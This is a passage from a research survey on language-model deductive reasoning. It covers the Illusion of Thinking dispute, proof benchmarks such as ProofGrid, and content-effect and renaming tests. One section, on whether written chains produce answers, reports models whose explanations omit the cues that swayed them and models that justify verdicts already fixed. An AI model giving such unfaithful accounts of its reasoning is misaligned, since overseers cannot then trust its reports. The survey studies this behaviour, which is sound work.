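Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. It makes two main objections. The first is that long solutions do not fit within a model's output limit, and that models sometimes stop on purpose, writing that the pattern continues. The second is that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, actors and their agents must cross a river, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. The puzzle has no solution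 with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the Apple researchers counted the models' answers as failures.

The objection about River Crossing was correct, and the Apple researchers removed those puzzles. The objection about output limits explains much less. Lawsen estimates that a move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, but most models collapsed before nine. He suggests that the models misjudge how much room they have. But in the revised paper, the Apple researchers report that the models made illegal or wrong moves rather than merely stopping early. These errors typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first hundred moves with ten. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

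Lawsen also asked several models, in only a few trials, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. This shows that the models can state the method, but the program is a standard textbook exercise, so they could have retrieved it. Writing it does not require them to keep track of the disks.

Asking for fewer moves at a time reduces the output problem further. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a few moves, then continue from the resulting position. The model still had difficulty at around eight disks. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, let a model make each move through a tool and see the new position. This did not delay the collapse in performance either.

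The results for River Crossing were quite different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles with a solution, Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It did worst with four and five pairs and a boat that held three. A larger boat allows a simple pattern that works for any number of pairs, while the small puzzles have very few safe sequences of crossings. Difficulty here depended on how hard each move was to find, so the number of moves was a poor guide to it.

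The sudden collapse is weaker evidence against reasoning than it looks. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, found similar sharp drops on nine kinds of puzzle with newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They expected genuine reasoning to deteriorate gradually and pattern matching to fail abruptly, but a system that almost always applies the rules correctly can also fail abruptly, because errors compound. In the Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that got 99.9% of its moves right, with independent errors and no corrections, would solve 88% of puzzles with seven disks, 60% with nine, 13% with eleven and 2% with twelve.

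The Apple data do not quite fit that explanation either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, although the rules for each move are the same, so its error rate per move was apparently higher in larger puzzles. After the corrections, the paper still supports the claim that these models of early 2025 knew a procedure but could not follow it reliably for a few hundred moves.

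### Following a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that such failures are errors in executing a plan and should not count against a model's ability to reason. They designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. The researchers then name words from the list, and the model has to look up their numbers and keep a running total.

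Without written reasoning, nearly all the models tested got the first word right almost every time. But when given 15 words one at a time, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting them all right. Its accuracy on each new word fell as the task went on.

The researchers suspected that earlier mistakes were causing later ones, so they replaced the model's previous answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was on its hundredth turn. Very large models stayed almost perfectly accurate when the history was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors. Language models learn to continue text in the way it began, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another mistake. The models' errors are therefore not independent, and long chains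 fail sooner than first-step accuracy would suggest.

Reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, even when every earlier answer was wrong. It also allowed models to process many more words at once. The researchers looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time:

| Model | Words in the list |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
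| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors are independent, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, and Gemini's about one in 500. Large models that did not write out their reasoning could not handle more than six words.

This is strong evidence that reasoning models can repeat a simple operation very reliably. It is weaker evidence about long proofs, because the order of addition does not matter. A model can add the numbers in groups and combine the results, as Sinha and colleagues point out, whereas the steps of a proof often depend on earlier ones. Separating execution from reasoning also does not settle whether a model can complete a long proof. Someone who knows that modus ponens is valid but misapplies it every fifty steps cannot be relied on for a proof of a hundred steps.

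### Newer models, with and without code

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 with high reasoning effort. Each problem has a hidden formula with many terms. The model gets the first terms and 32 examples, and must work out the next term. Each example is a row of zeros and ones with the formula's result for that row.

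In each row, one bit switches a term on or off. A term that is on counts as 1 if three particular bits are all 1, and the formula's result is 1 if an odd number of terms count as 1. The model has to evaluate the known terms in a row and cancel their effect to get the contribution of the unknown term. Once it has done this for enough rows, it can find which three of the twelve bits determine the unknown term. There are 220 possible sets of three, so a random guess would rarely be right.

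| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Claude Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Koplow and colleagues call the number of known terms the depth, but it measures the amount of work, because a model can cancel the terms in any order. With 127 known terms, about 64 are on in a typical row, so using all 32 rows takes around 2,000 small evaluations. One mistake in a row reverses that row's result. OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra handles unwritten chains much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may well do better on this test too.

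Nearly all of the difference came from running code. A further experiment with two smaller Qwen3 models suggests that this is because the models could not carry out a correct procedure themselves, even when they had it in front of them. After a model had solved one step with 31 known terms by writing and running a program, the researchers left the program and its output in the text, gave the model new examples for the next step and stopped it from running code. Both models scored less than 1%, no better than guessing, and three chances to revise their answers did not help.

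## Tests that grade the written steps

Most tests of deduction grade only the final answer, and a model can reach a right answer by a bad argument. Suppose a box holds a brown marble or a black one, but not both, and it holds a pink marble if and only if it holds a brown one. Then it holds a pink marble or a black one, but not both. Here is a bad argument for that conclusion: "Suppose there is a pink marble. Then there is a brown one, so there is no black one. The conclusion is therefore true." This shows that the box can't hold both a pink and a black marble, but not that it must hold one of them.

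Changing one premise shows the gap in the argument. If a pink marble guarantees a brown one but not the reverse, the box may hold only a brown marble, so the conclusion no longer follows, even though the argument reads the same as before. Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, gave essentially this argument for a puzzle of the second kind and wrongly answered "true", though the same argument would have earned full marks on a puzzle of the first kind.

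*Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024) was an early study that graded the reasoning as well as the answers. Five open models attempted 12 marble puzzles five times each, and two annotators read all 300 responses. Llama 2 70B answered correctly in 57% of its responses but reasoned soundly in only 32%. The smallest Llama 2 answered 47% correctly and never reasoned soundly. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the correct answers were almost no evidence of inference. In a few responses, sound reasoning was followed by a wrong answer.

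Those models are obsolete, but the problem remains. Some of ProLong's correct "unprovable" verdicts were paired with the wrong missing fact. Reading responses by hand is slow, and a model that grades them can make mistakes. If the tested model writes a formal proof, an ordinary program can check every step.

### A proof and four things to do with it

ProofGrid, a test that Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, describe, uses natural deduction for most of its tasks. This is a style of formal proof that stays fairly close to ordinary argument. Each line applies a named rule to premises, earlier conclusions or temporary assumptions. Given the premises "if A then B" and "if B then C", one can prove "if A then C" like this:

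1. Assume A.
2. B, by modus ponens from the first premise and line 1.
3. C, by modus ponens from the second premise and line 2.
4. If A then C, which ends the assumption.

A is unproven, so lines 2 and 3 hold only under the assumption that it is true. A later line that used B as an established fact would be an error.

ProofGrid's notation is simple enough to explain in the prompt, and its letters don't stand for anything, so factual knowledge is no help. It has 15 tasks, of four main types:

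- In proof writing, the model gets the premises and the goal and writes the whole proof.
- In proof checking, it must say whether a proof is correct and, if not, identify the first error.
- In masking, it restores many small missing pieces, such as the "B" and the "modus ponens" in line 2.
- In gap-filling, it replaces whole missing stretches, such as lines 2 and 3 together.

The restored pieces may differ from the originals, as long as the completed proof is correct.

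### Slips of notation and errors of logic

A strict proof checker rejects some proofs whose reasoning is sound. In one problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro explained a correct strategy in English, then made an error near the start of the formal proof. In ProofGrid, "P and Q and R" means "P and (Q and R)", so the left half is P, but Gemini wrote "P and Q". The prompt stated this convention, so Gemini did make a mistake, but the mistake was in how it grouped the terms rather than in its reasoning.

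Arkoudas and Batzoglou therefore built a second, "instrumented" checker. It repairs missing brackets and semicolons and ignores harmless slips such as writing "B and A" for "A and B". It stops only at serious errors, such as using a statement that hasn't been established or applying a rule to the wrong kind of formula. On the basic writing task, it made about 2.5 repairs per proof for o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model.

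They ran 24 models, released from late 2024 onwards, and the table gives results for seven. The first column comes from the strict checker, and the other columns come from the instrumented checker.

| Model | Writing, strict | Writing | Checking | Masking | Gap-filling | Harder writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 99% | 94% | 98% | 92% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 99% | 92% | 89% | 94% | 14% |
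| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 98% | 92% | 90% | 93% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 94% | 90% | 81% | 75% | 36% |
| o3 | 53% | 80% | 82% | 75% | 77% | 39% |
| o4-mini | 30% | 57% | 79% | 49% | 45% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 15% | 23% | 5% | 1% | 0% |

The best models score close to the maximum on the basic tasks. Across all 24 models, the instrumented checker raised writing scores by an average of 19 percentage points. Mid-ranked models gained the most, because the weakest seldom wrote a sound proof that the checker could recover and the strongest needed little help.

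The basic writing problems are easy, however. Three-quarters of them use no more than three letters, which allow at most eight combinations of true and false, and 90% have a known proof of 36 lines or fewer. The harder writing problems describe an electronic circuit whose output is wrong, and the model must prove that at least one component is faulty. They typically use 18 letters, which allow 262,144 combinations. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 99% on the basic problems and 14% on the circuit problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94% on the circuit problems, but 44% under the strict checker. These problems all follow one pattern, so a model may score high because it has found a method for that pattern. Claude's drop shows that skill with short proofs doesn't automatically carry over to harder problems.

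Notation slips and logic errors are also more closely related than the two checkers make them appear. In gap-filling, models that needed more repairs per 100 lines solved fewer problems (correlation −0.82). Some plans were bad too. In one problem, GPT-5 had to prove "A and C", where A was the difficult part and required an argument by contradiction. GPT-5 showed at length how C follows from A, then asserted A where nothing supported it.

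Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested how well models check proofs. When they counted only the yes-or-no verdict, GPT-4o scored 51%, about what guessing gives, and o3 scored 92%. When the models also had to identify the error in a faulty proof, GPT-4o scored 23% and o3 scored 82%.

### Why longer proofs hurt some tasks more

Models' accuracy at checking proofs fell only gradually as the proofs grew to about 50 lines, and the best models stayed above 80% throughout. Accuracy at restoring masked pieces fell much more steeply with length. Most of the weaker models were already close to zero on proofs of 30 to 35 lines, but Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly declined.

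Both tasks require a long run of correct decisions, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that different error rates explain the difference. If a model misjudges one correct line in 1,000, it will accept a correct 60-line proof 94% of the time. If it gets one mask in 100 wrong, it will restore all 60 masks only 55% of the time. Restoring a piece is plausibly more error-prone, because the model has to produce the exact formula instead of recognizing it. An incorrect proof is also less work to check, since the model can stop at the first error.

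Masking would also get harder faster than checking as proofs get longer, even if the error rates were equal, because the masked proofs have about 1.7 masks for every line that can contain one. A proof with 30 such lines requires about 50 correct answers.

The advantage of checking doesn't last at much greater lengths. For three challenge tasks, Arkoudas and Batzoglou used proofs of several hundred lines and tested only the strongest models, adding GPT-5.4:

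| Model | Checking | Masking | Gap-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 44% | 38% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 32% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 34% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 6% | 0% |

None of the models comes near solving these tasks. The 50 proofs for checking have 720 to 987 lines, with an average of 839. Since 41 are correct, a program that always answered "correct" would get 82% of the verdicts right. GPT-5.4 got about 26 verdicts wrong, and only nine proofs contain an error, so it must have rejected at least 17 correct ones. A tiny error rate per line could cause this, because a model that wrongly objects to one line in 1,000 will reject more than half of all correct proofs of average length.

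Arkoudas and Batzoglou tried some of the long masked proofs by hand and found it fairly easy to make steady progress. Each missing piece is easier to restore than those in the short proofs, because more of the surrounding text is visible. A typical long proof is missing around 600 pieces, so if errors were independent, GPT-5.4's 38% success rate would mean about one error per 600 pieces. Its actual error rate may be lower, since attempts that produced nothing within 30 minutes also counted as failures.

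### Steps that a model writes but would reject

A person who writes a proof and later checks it should usually judge its steps the same way both times. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write a proof with an invalid step, then correctly reject the same inference when they see it alone. Models also sometimes reject a correct proof they wrote earlier.

The Epistemic Stability Index measures how well a model's judgments agree across related tasks. For example, it can compare the steps in a model's proofs with the model's separate judgments of whether the conclusions of those steps follow. Even leading models were highly unstable by this measure, including some that scored well on the individual tasks.

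A model that can recognize a bad step it wrote evidently has some of the knowledge it needed to avoid writing it. In the terms Mitchell borrows from psychology, the error looks more like a failure of performance than of competence. But rejecting bad steps is evidence of competence only if the model also accepts good ones. Half of the 300 proofs in the basic checking task were correct, yet DeepSeek-V3 rejected 291 of them. It would probably reject a step shown alone, whether or not the step was valid.

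Showing a step alone also removes the surrounding text. Models solve other problems better when the input is shorter, so part of the instability may come from the length of the proof. That would still be a serious weakness, because a model most needs to apply the rules correctly in long proofs.

Length can't easily explain why models applied inconsistent standards within the checking task. De Morgan's law turns "not (P and Q)" into "not P or not Q", so "not (not A and C)" becomes "not not A or not C". GPT-5 rejected one proof for writing "A or not C" straight away, without first removing the double negation in a separate step, but accepted the same shortcut in another proof. The shortcut is logically harmless, so here GPT-5 was inconsistent about how strictly to apply the rules rather than about what follows.

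GPT-5.2 made a plainer mistake when it denied that "not B" and "not not B" are complementary. Its prompt defined two formulas as complementary if either one is the negation of the other, and GPT-5.2 accepted steps elsewhere that depended on this definition.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou conclude that the model has no coherent principle on this point. It might also have the right principle and misapply it at random. Repeating the same question many times, and then moving the step into other proofs, could distinguish the two explanations. Random slips would vary between repetitions, and a majority vote would remove most of them. If the verdict depended on the surrounding proof, the model would make the same mistake each time the question was repeated, and voting wouldn't help.

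### When training on written proofs helps

Writing out steps greatly increases what a transformer can compute, but it also gives the model more chances to make mistakes. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan compared the two effects in *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) using PITA, a set of over 23 million statements in propositional logic with computer-checked proofs. They trained two versions of each of several open models, one to write a proof before answering "true" or "false" and the other to answer immediately. The test statements needed longer proofs than any in the training data.

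The title refers to the shapes of two French loaves. A "boule" is a broad, shallow set of problems, with many different statements that mostly have short proofs. A "baguette" is narrower and, in the clearest case, has very long proofs. Models that wrote proofs usually did better than models that answered immediately on the broad sets, especially if they were larger, but they did worse on the narrow sets, by as much as 50 percentage points.

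That gap occurred on versions of the pigeonhole principle, the fact that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two. A person can see this by counting, but a proof in propositional logic can be exponentially long. Tong and colleagues restricted each pigeon to certain holes, which makes simple counting less useful. However, a model may still find another pattern in such a narrow family of statements.

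The other narrow set barely requires inference. Deciding whether "A or B or C" follows from B only requires finding B in the list, which is mostly retrieval by the definitions used here. So even when models answer correctly right away on these sets, that doesn't show that they silently carried out long deductions.

The written proofs generally did not lead the models to wrong answers either. Models that wrote proofs made fewer ordinary errors, such as calling a false statement true, but on the deep problems they often kept writing and never reached an answer. Tong and colleagues also checked the generated proofs with Lean and found that some correct answers followed invalid proofs.

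They then built a simpler task to see how such a reversal could arise. The task has several separate chains of symbols, in which each symbol implies the next, and a one-layer transformer must say whether one symbol implies another. One version lists the whole chain before answering, and another answers immediately. When the researchers added more chains, the listing version's accuracy on longer distances stayed the same, while the immediate version's accuracy fell roughly with the square of the number of chains.

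Longer chains had the opposite effect. Doubling the model's width doubled the chain length that the immediate version could learn, but raised it by only about 40% for the version that wrote out the list. Attention averages over the written symbols, so the one that matters counts for less as the list grows. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a research summary from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes this as diluting the information that the answer needs. The two symbols in every false example also came from different chains, so the immediate version could learn which symbols belonged together without learning their order.

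The PITA experiments trained models to imitate fixed proofs from a search program, including the program's dead ends. Reasoning models learn to write their own reasoning steps through reinforcement learning, and may learn to leave out dead ends or stop sooner. The PITA results are therefore better evidence about the drawbacks of imitating long proofs than about whether a model such as GPT-5 should write less.

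### Does the written chain produce the answer?

Even a valid chain of thought might be a justification for an answer the model had already reached. Mondorf and Plank describe two 2023 experiments that tested this. Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues in the prompts of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1. The cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations often didn't mention them. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or inserted errors, then checked whether the answer changed. How much the models relied on the written steps varied widely between models and tasks, and in some cases they hardly used them.

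Some of the explanations in ProofGrid clearly did not produce the verdicts they came with. GPT-4.1 rejected a correct proof, then wrote a long explanation of the supposed error and ended by finding none. Grok-4 did the same with another proof, ending its description of the error with "Yes. Fine. I think the proof is correct." The required answer format puts the verdict before the explanation, so the models had probably committed to a verdict before working through the proof. These explanations are separate from any hidden reasoning that Grok-4 may have done first.

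When a model can't do a task in a single pass, it must rely at least partly on the text it writes. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, could reliably answer questions that linked four facts only when it wrote something before answering. But text can help without forming a valid argument. Even a meaningless string of numbers in the prompt helped Gemini 3 Pro with two-step questions, and Valmeekam and colleagues found that training could improve a model's answers without making its written steps more valid.

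The steps may be more trustworthy when a task offers no easier way to get the answer. That could explain why almost all the statements were correct in chains that ended in correct answers on ScaleLogic, where resemblance does little to distinguish the right option from the wrong ones.

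## Tests that keep the logic and change the words

These two arguments have the same logical form, so both are valid:

- All poodles are dogs, and all dogs are mammals. Therefore all poodles are mammals.
- All poodles are cats, and all cats are reptiles. Therefore all poodles are reptiles.

The second conclusion is false, but it follows logically from its premises. Someone who judges arguments by their form accepts both, while someone who judges them by whether the conclusion sounds right accepts only the first. Researchers therefore give models pairs of problems that share a logical form and differ only in names, subject matter or irrelevant detail. A model that relies on the form alone should score the same on both versions. The comparison is fair only if nothing else changes, which has proved hard to arrange.

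### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

Psychologists tried this design on people first. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave three kinds of new problems to people and to models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2.

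In the easiest problems, people and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...". Both were nearly always right, and content made no significant difference. On syllogisms, both were much more likely to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable.

The hardest problem was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct choice is to turn over the D and the 7, because only a D without a 3 breaks the rule. Most people choose the D and the 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". The models also did better with realistic rules. They were generally more accurate than the people, but their content effects were larger.

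Newer models show much smaller content effects if they write out their steps. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models with up to 32 billion parameters on syllogisms about familiar categories such as dogs and canines. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, an ordinary model, and Qwen3-14B, a small reasoning model:

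| Argument and conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, no written steps | Qwen2.5-32B, written steps | Qwen3-14B, no written steps | Qwen3-14B, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

Bertolazzi and colleagues measure the content effect as the gain in a model's accuracy when a conclusion's plausibility matches the argument's validity. They calculate this gain separately for valid and invalid arguments, then average the two. Writing out the steps cut the effect from 35 percentage points to about 10 for Qwen2.5, and from 21 to under 2 for Qwen3. Qwen2.5 still accepted about 13% of the invalid arguments with plausible conclusions, but none of those with implausible ones.

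The SemEval-2026 Task 11 competition invited researchers to build systems without this bias. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model and simple pattern matching to translate each syllogism into a standard form, then looked the form up in a table of the 24 valid ones. Their system got a perfect score on the first part of the competition. Another entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), translated the sentences into first-order logic and used a theorem prover to check whether the argument was valid. Both methods discard the content before judging the argument. Syllogisms need so little inference that a table of 24 entries is enough to judge them. They are a good test of whether a model can ignore content, but provide little evidence about whether it can build a long proof.

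### Symbols in place of words

Familiar words can also supply facts that the model was supposed to derive. *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners* (Tang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which models were given the facts of a family tree and rules such as "the sister of someone's mother is that person's aunt", then asked whether further statements were true. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 91.1%. It scored 67.6% when the researchers replaced relations such as "parent" with symbols such as "r1". Guessing would have scored 50%.

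GPT-4's accuracy evidently depended partly on the words. In a related experiment, it scored 90.0% with the rules and 90.4% without them, because it had already learned what words like "aunt" mean. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the relation names, so that the rules contradicted ordinary usage, it scored 73.4%. However, the versions also differed in notation. The researchers used whichever notation gave the better results, usually English for the familiar words and logical notation for the symbols.

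On ProofWriter, which has sentences like "The squirrel needs the dog", replacing words with symbols made almost no difference. With no worked examples, ChatGPT scored 69.0% on one-step problems with the original words and 69.1% with symbols. On the family trees, under the same conditions, it scored 66.1% with words and 52.6% with symbols. Common knowledge doesn't help in deciding what a squirrel needs, so the symbols removed little that the model could have used. The ProofWriter test also changed less of the text, since it left verbs such as "needs" in place.

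Meaningless symbols are no longer much of an obstacle in short problems. The best recent models were nearly perfect on ProofGrid's basic proofs and ProLong's shallowest problems, both of which use such symbols. Neither test has a matching version in familiar words, so they can't show whether the symbols still make problems slightly harder.

Misleading symbols still cause errors. *Semantic Deception* (2025) tested four models, two of them reasoning models, on simple tasks with newly defined symbols. Associations with the symbols' ordinary meanings significantly lowered the reasoning models' accuracy, even on tasks as simple as addition. The study suggests that a chain of thought may strengthen these associations, whereas it reduced the influence of plausible conclusions in syllogisms. One possible reason is that the model has to keep writing the misleading symbol, and each repetition is another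 chance to revert to the usual meaning. Swapping the meanings of operators in a programming language creates a similar problem.

### Disguised planning problems

The best-known renaming test is Mystery Blocksworld, a renamed version of the block-stacking puzzle that Kambhampati's group used. By 2024, ordinary language models had solved up to 62.6% of the standard problems but under 5% of the renamed ones, so they clearly relied on the names.

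*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a much harder test of the same kind. It used 360 newly generated problems, 45 in each of eight planning domains, including Blocks World, Sokoban (a warehouse puzzle) and a transport problem. The older Blocks World test had at most five blocks, while this one had up to 477, and some plans needed more than 1,000 steps. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, properties and objects. A program checked every plan, and the models could not use tools.

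| Solver | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The effect has therefore shrunk a great deal in the best models, but unevenly. On the Blocks World problems, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 19 solved to 3 when the words were changed, and GPT-5 fell from 21 to 12. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 35 to 39, presumably by chance, so differences of a few problems in one domain probably mean little.

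Recognizing the original puzzles does not explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did so well on the disguised versions. Its chains of thought show that it often recognized the puzzle in four of the domains, including Blocks World and Sokoban. It could then have retrieved a familiar strategy, such as putting all the blocks on the table before building the required stacks. But it never recognized the other four domains, and it solved seven fewer problems with the disguise than without it in both groups.

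It did write many more tokens on the disguised problems, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Part of the increase may come from the random strings themselves, which usually take more tokens than ordinary words. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) used a different disguise, rewriting Blocks World as a puzzle about a graph. Gemini 3 Pro still did well, and its plans were close to the shortest possible.

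### Word problems with new numbers and extra details

Models may have seen GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, during training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. New numbers lowered accuracy more than new names did. GPT-4o's drop was negligible, but Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data and cannot perform genuine logical reasoning.

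The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models, all with under 30 billion parameters. Their analysis took into account that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. The drop was statistically significant for only eight models. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which a model may multiply wrongly even if it has understood what to multiply. After adjusting for this, the drop was no longer significant for four of those eight.

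A drop that is not statistically significant can still be real, especially with only 100 original questions. But the count of 21 out of 25 models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same 100 questions. If those questions were slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would appear to get worse. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models were repeating patterns from training.

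A second experiment in *GSM-Symbolic* added to each problem one clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. This had a larger effect than the first experiment, lowering accuracy by up to 65%. The models tested included o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning models.

Writing a clause that is clearly irrelevant is not easy. Suppose a theatre sells 40 tickets on Friday and 30 on Saturday, and the question is how many people saw the play. It is irrelevant that five of Saturday's customers were teachers, but if five arrived late, they might have missed the play. A model that subtracts those five has perhaps read too much into the sentence, but it has not made a mistake in logic. Unless someone has checked the clauses for this ambiguity, readers cannot tell how much of a low score comes from mistakes in logic and how much from reading too much into a clause.

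*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compared new tempting clauses, written by Claude Opus 4.7, with harmless filler. Filler without digits made no measurable difference. When the models wrote out their steps, filler with digits lowered accuracy by about five percentage points, and the tempting clauses lowered it by about twice as much. The effect remains but is far smaller than the largest drops of 2024. It seems to come mainly from numbers, perhaps because school problems rarely include a number that the solver doesn't need.

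### Repeated and reordered premises

Repeating a premise or reordering the premises doesn't change what follows from them. *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs* (Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2025) applies such changes to problems that take at most three steps. One example has the premises "Alice is not judgmental or Alice is sincere", "Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid" and "Alice is not timid". The first two imply that Alice is sincere or timid, and the third rules out timid, so she is sincere.

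The researchers trained eight small open models on 100,000 problems to answer immediately whether a conclusion followed. On new three-step problems of the same kind, the models scored between 94% and 98%. The researchers then tested them on problems generated by the two methods that Zhang and colleagues had used with BERT. The best models still scored about 97% or 98%, but the worst fell to 69%. These problems required no more steps, but they listed the simple facts last, and one method repeated some premises.

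Ariyani and colleagues then varied these features separately for one of the better models, Llama 3.1 8B. Repeating up to ten premises clearly lowered its accuracy on both new sets. Putting the simple facts first lowered it by as much as 14%. Training on more varied examples reduced both weaknesses but did not remove them. After training with varied positions, the model did worse on three-step problems from one of the new sets.

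This is good evidence that the models had learned shortcuts, since reasoning from a fact shouldn't depend on where the fact appears. But these models had to answer without writing any steps. GPT-4o scored 51% on the hardest three-step problems, about chance, and 66% when it wrote out its steps. The reasoning model o3-mini, with none of this special training, scored between 98% and 100% at every depth on all three sets. Its few errors still matter a little, because some were on problems that required no inference.

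### Longer chains and their parts

A model that has learned to combine "all a are b" with "all b are c" should be able to extend the chain to d, e and beyond. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, a paper by Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki from the 2026 KR conference on knowledge representation, calls this recursiveness. It contrasts this with compositionality, by which it means the ability to use part of a longer chain. A model that can get from a to d through b and c should also be able to conclude that all a are c.

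To test both, they gave models about 40 premises full of invented words, together with a conclusion, and asked for the smallest set of premises that proves it. They trained some models on chains of all lengths, some without the five shortest lengths of each type of syllogism, and some without the five longest. They then tested the models on the lengths that had been left out:

| Model | Short chains, trained on all lengths | Short chains, trained without them | Long chains, trained on all lengths | Long chains, trained without them |
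|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-base | 99% | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 76% | 83% | 82% |

Leaving out long chains made almost no difference, but leaving out short ones lowered accuracy by 15 and 22 percentage points. The models could build longer chains than they had seen, yet had trouble with pieces of the chains they had mastered. The size of the drop depended heavily on the type of syllogism. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 91% to 20% on one type, but only from 100% to 89% on a plain chain of "all" statements.

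But the absolute scores don't support a simple ranking of the two abilities. FLAN-T5-base scored slightly higher on the unseen short chains than on the unseen long ones, and the gap appears only when these scores are compared with those after full training. Some of GPT-4o-mini's errors were harmless, because it chose all the premises it needed and a few more. Counting those answers as correct would raise its score from 76% to about 85%. It had only seen answers with many premises, so it may have learned to give long answers as well as to find proofs.

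Neither model is a reasoning model, and both had to name the premises without writing out the proof. A model that writes out a chain uses a short piece of it at every step, which might make those pieces easier to learn. Vargas Guzmán and colleagues did not test this.

### What the comparison with people answers

The usual reply to tests of content effects is that people show them too. Even mathematics students and academic mathematicians have scored under 50% on abstract versions of the card task. Lampinen and colleagues also found that people and models tended to get the same syllogisms wrong, and that models were less confident about syllogisms that people took longer to judge. Hardly anyone could reason if reasoning meant ignoring content completely. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning comes in degrees and depends on content in both people and models.

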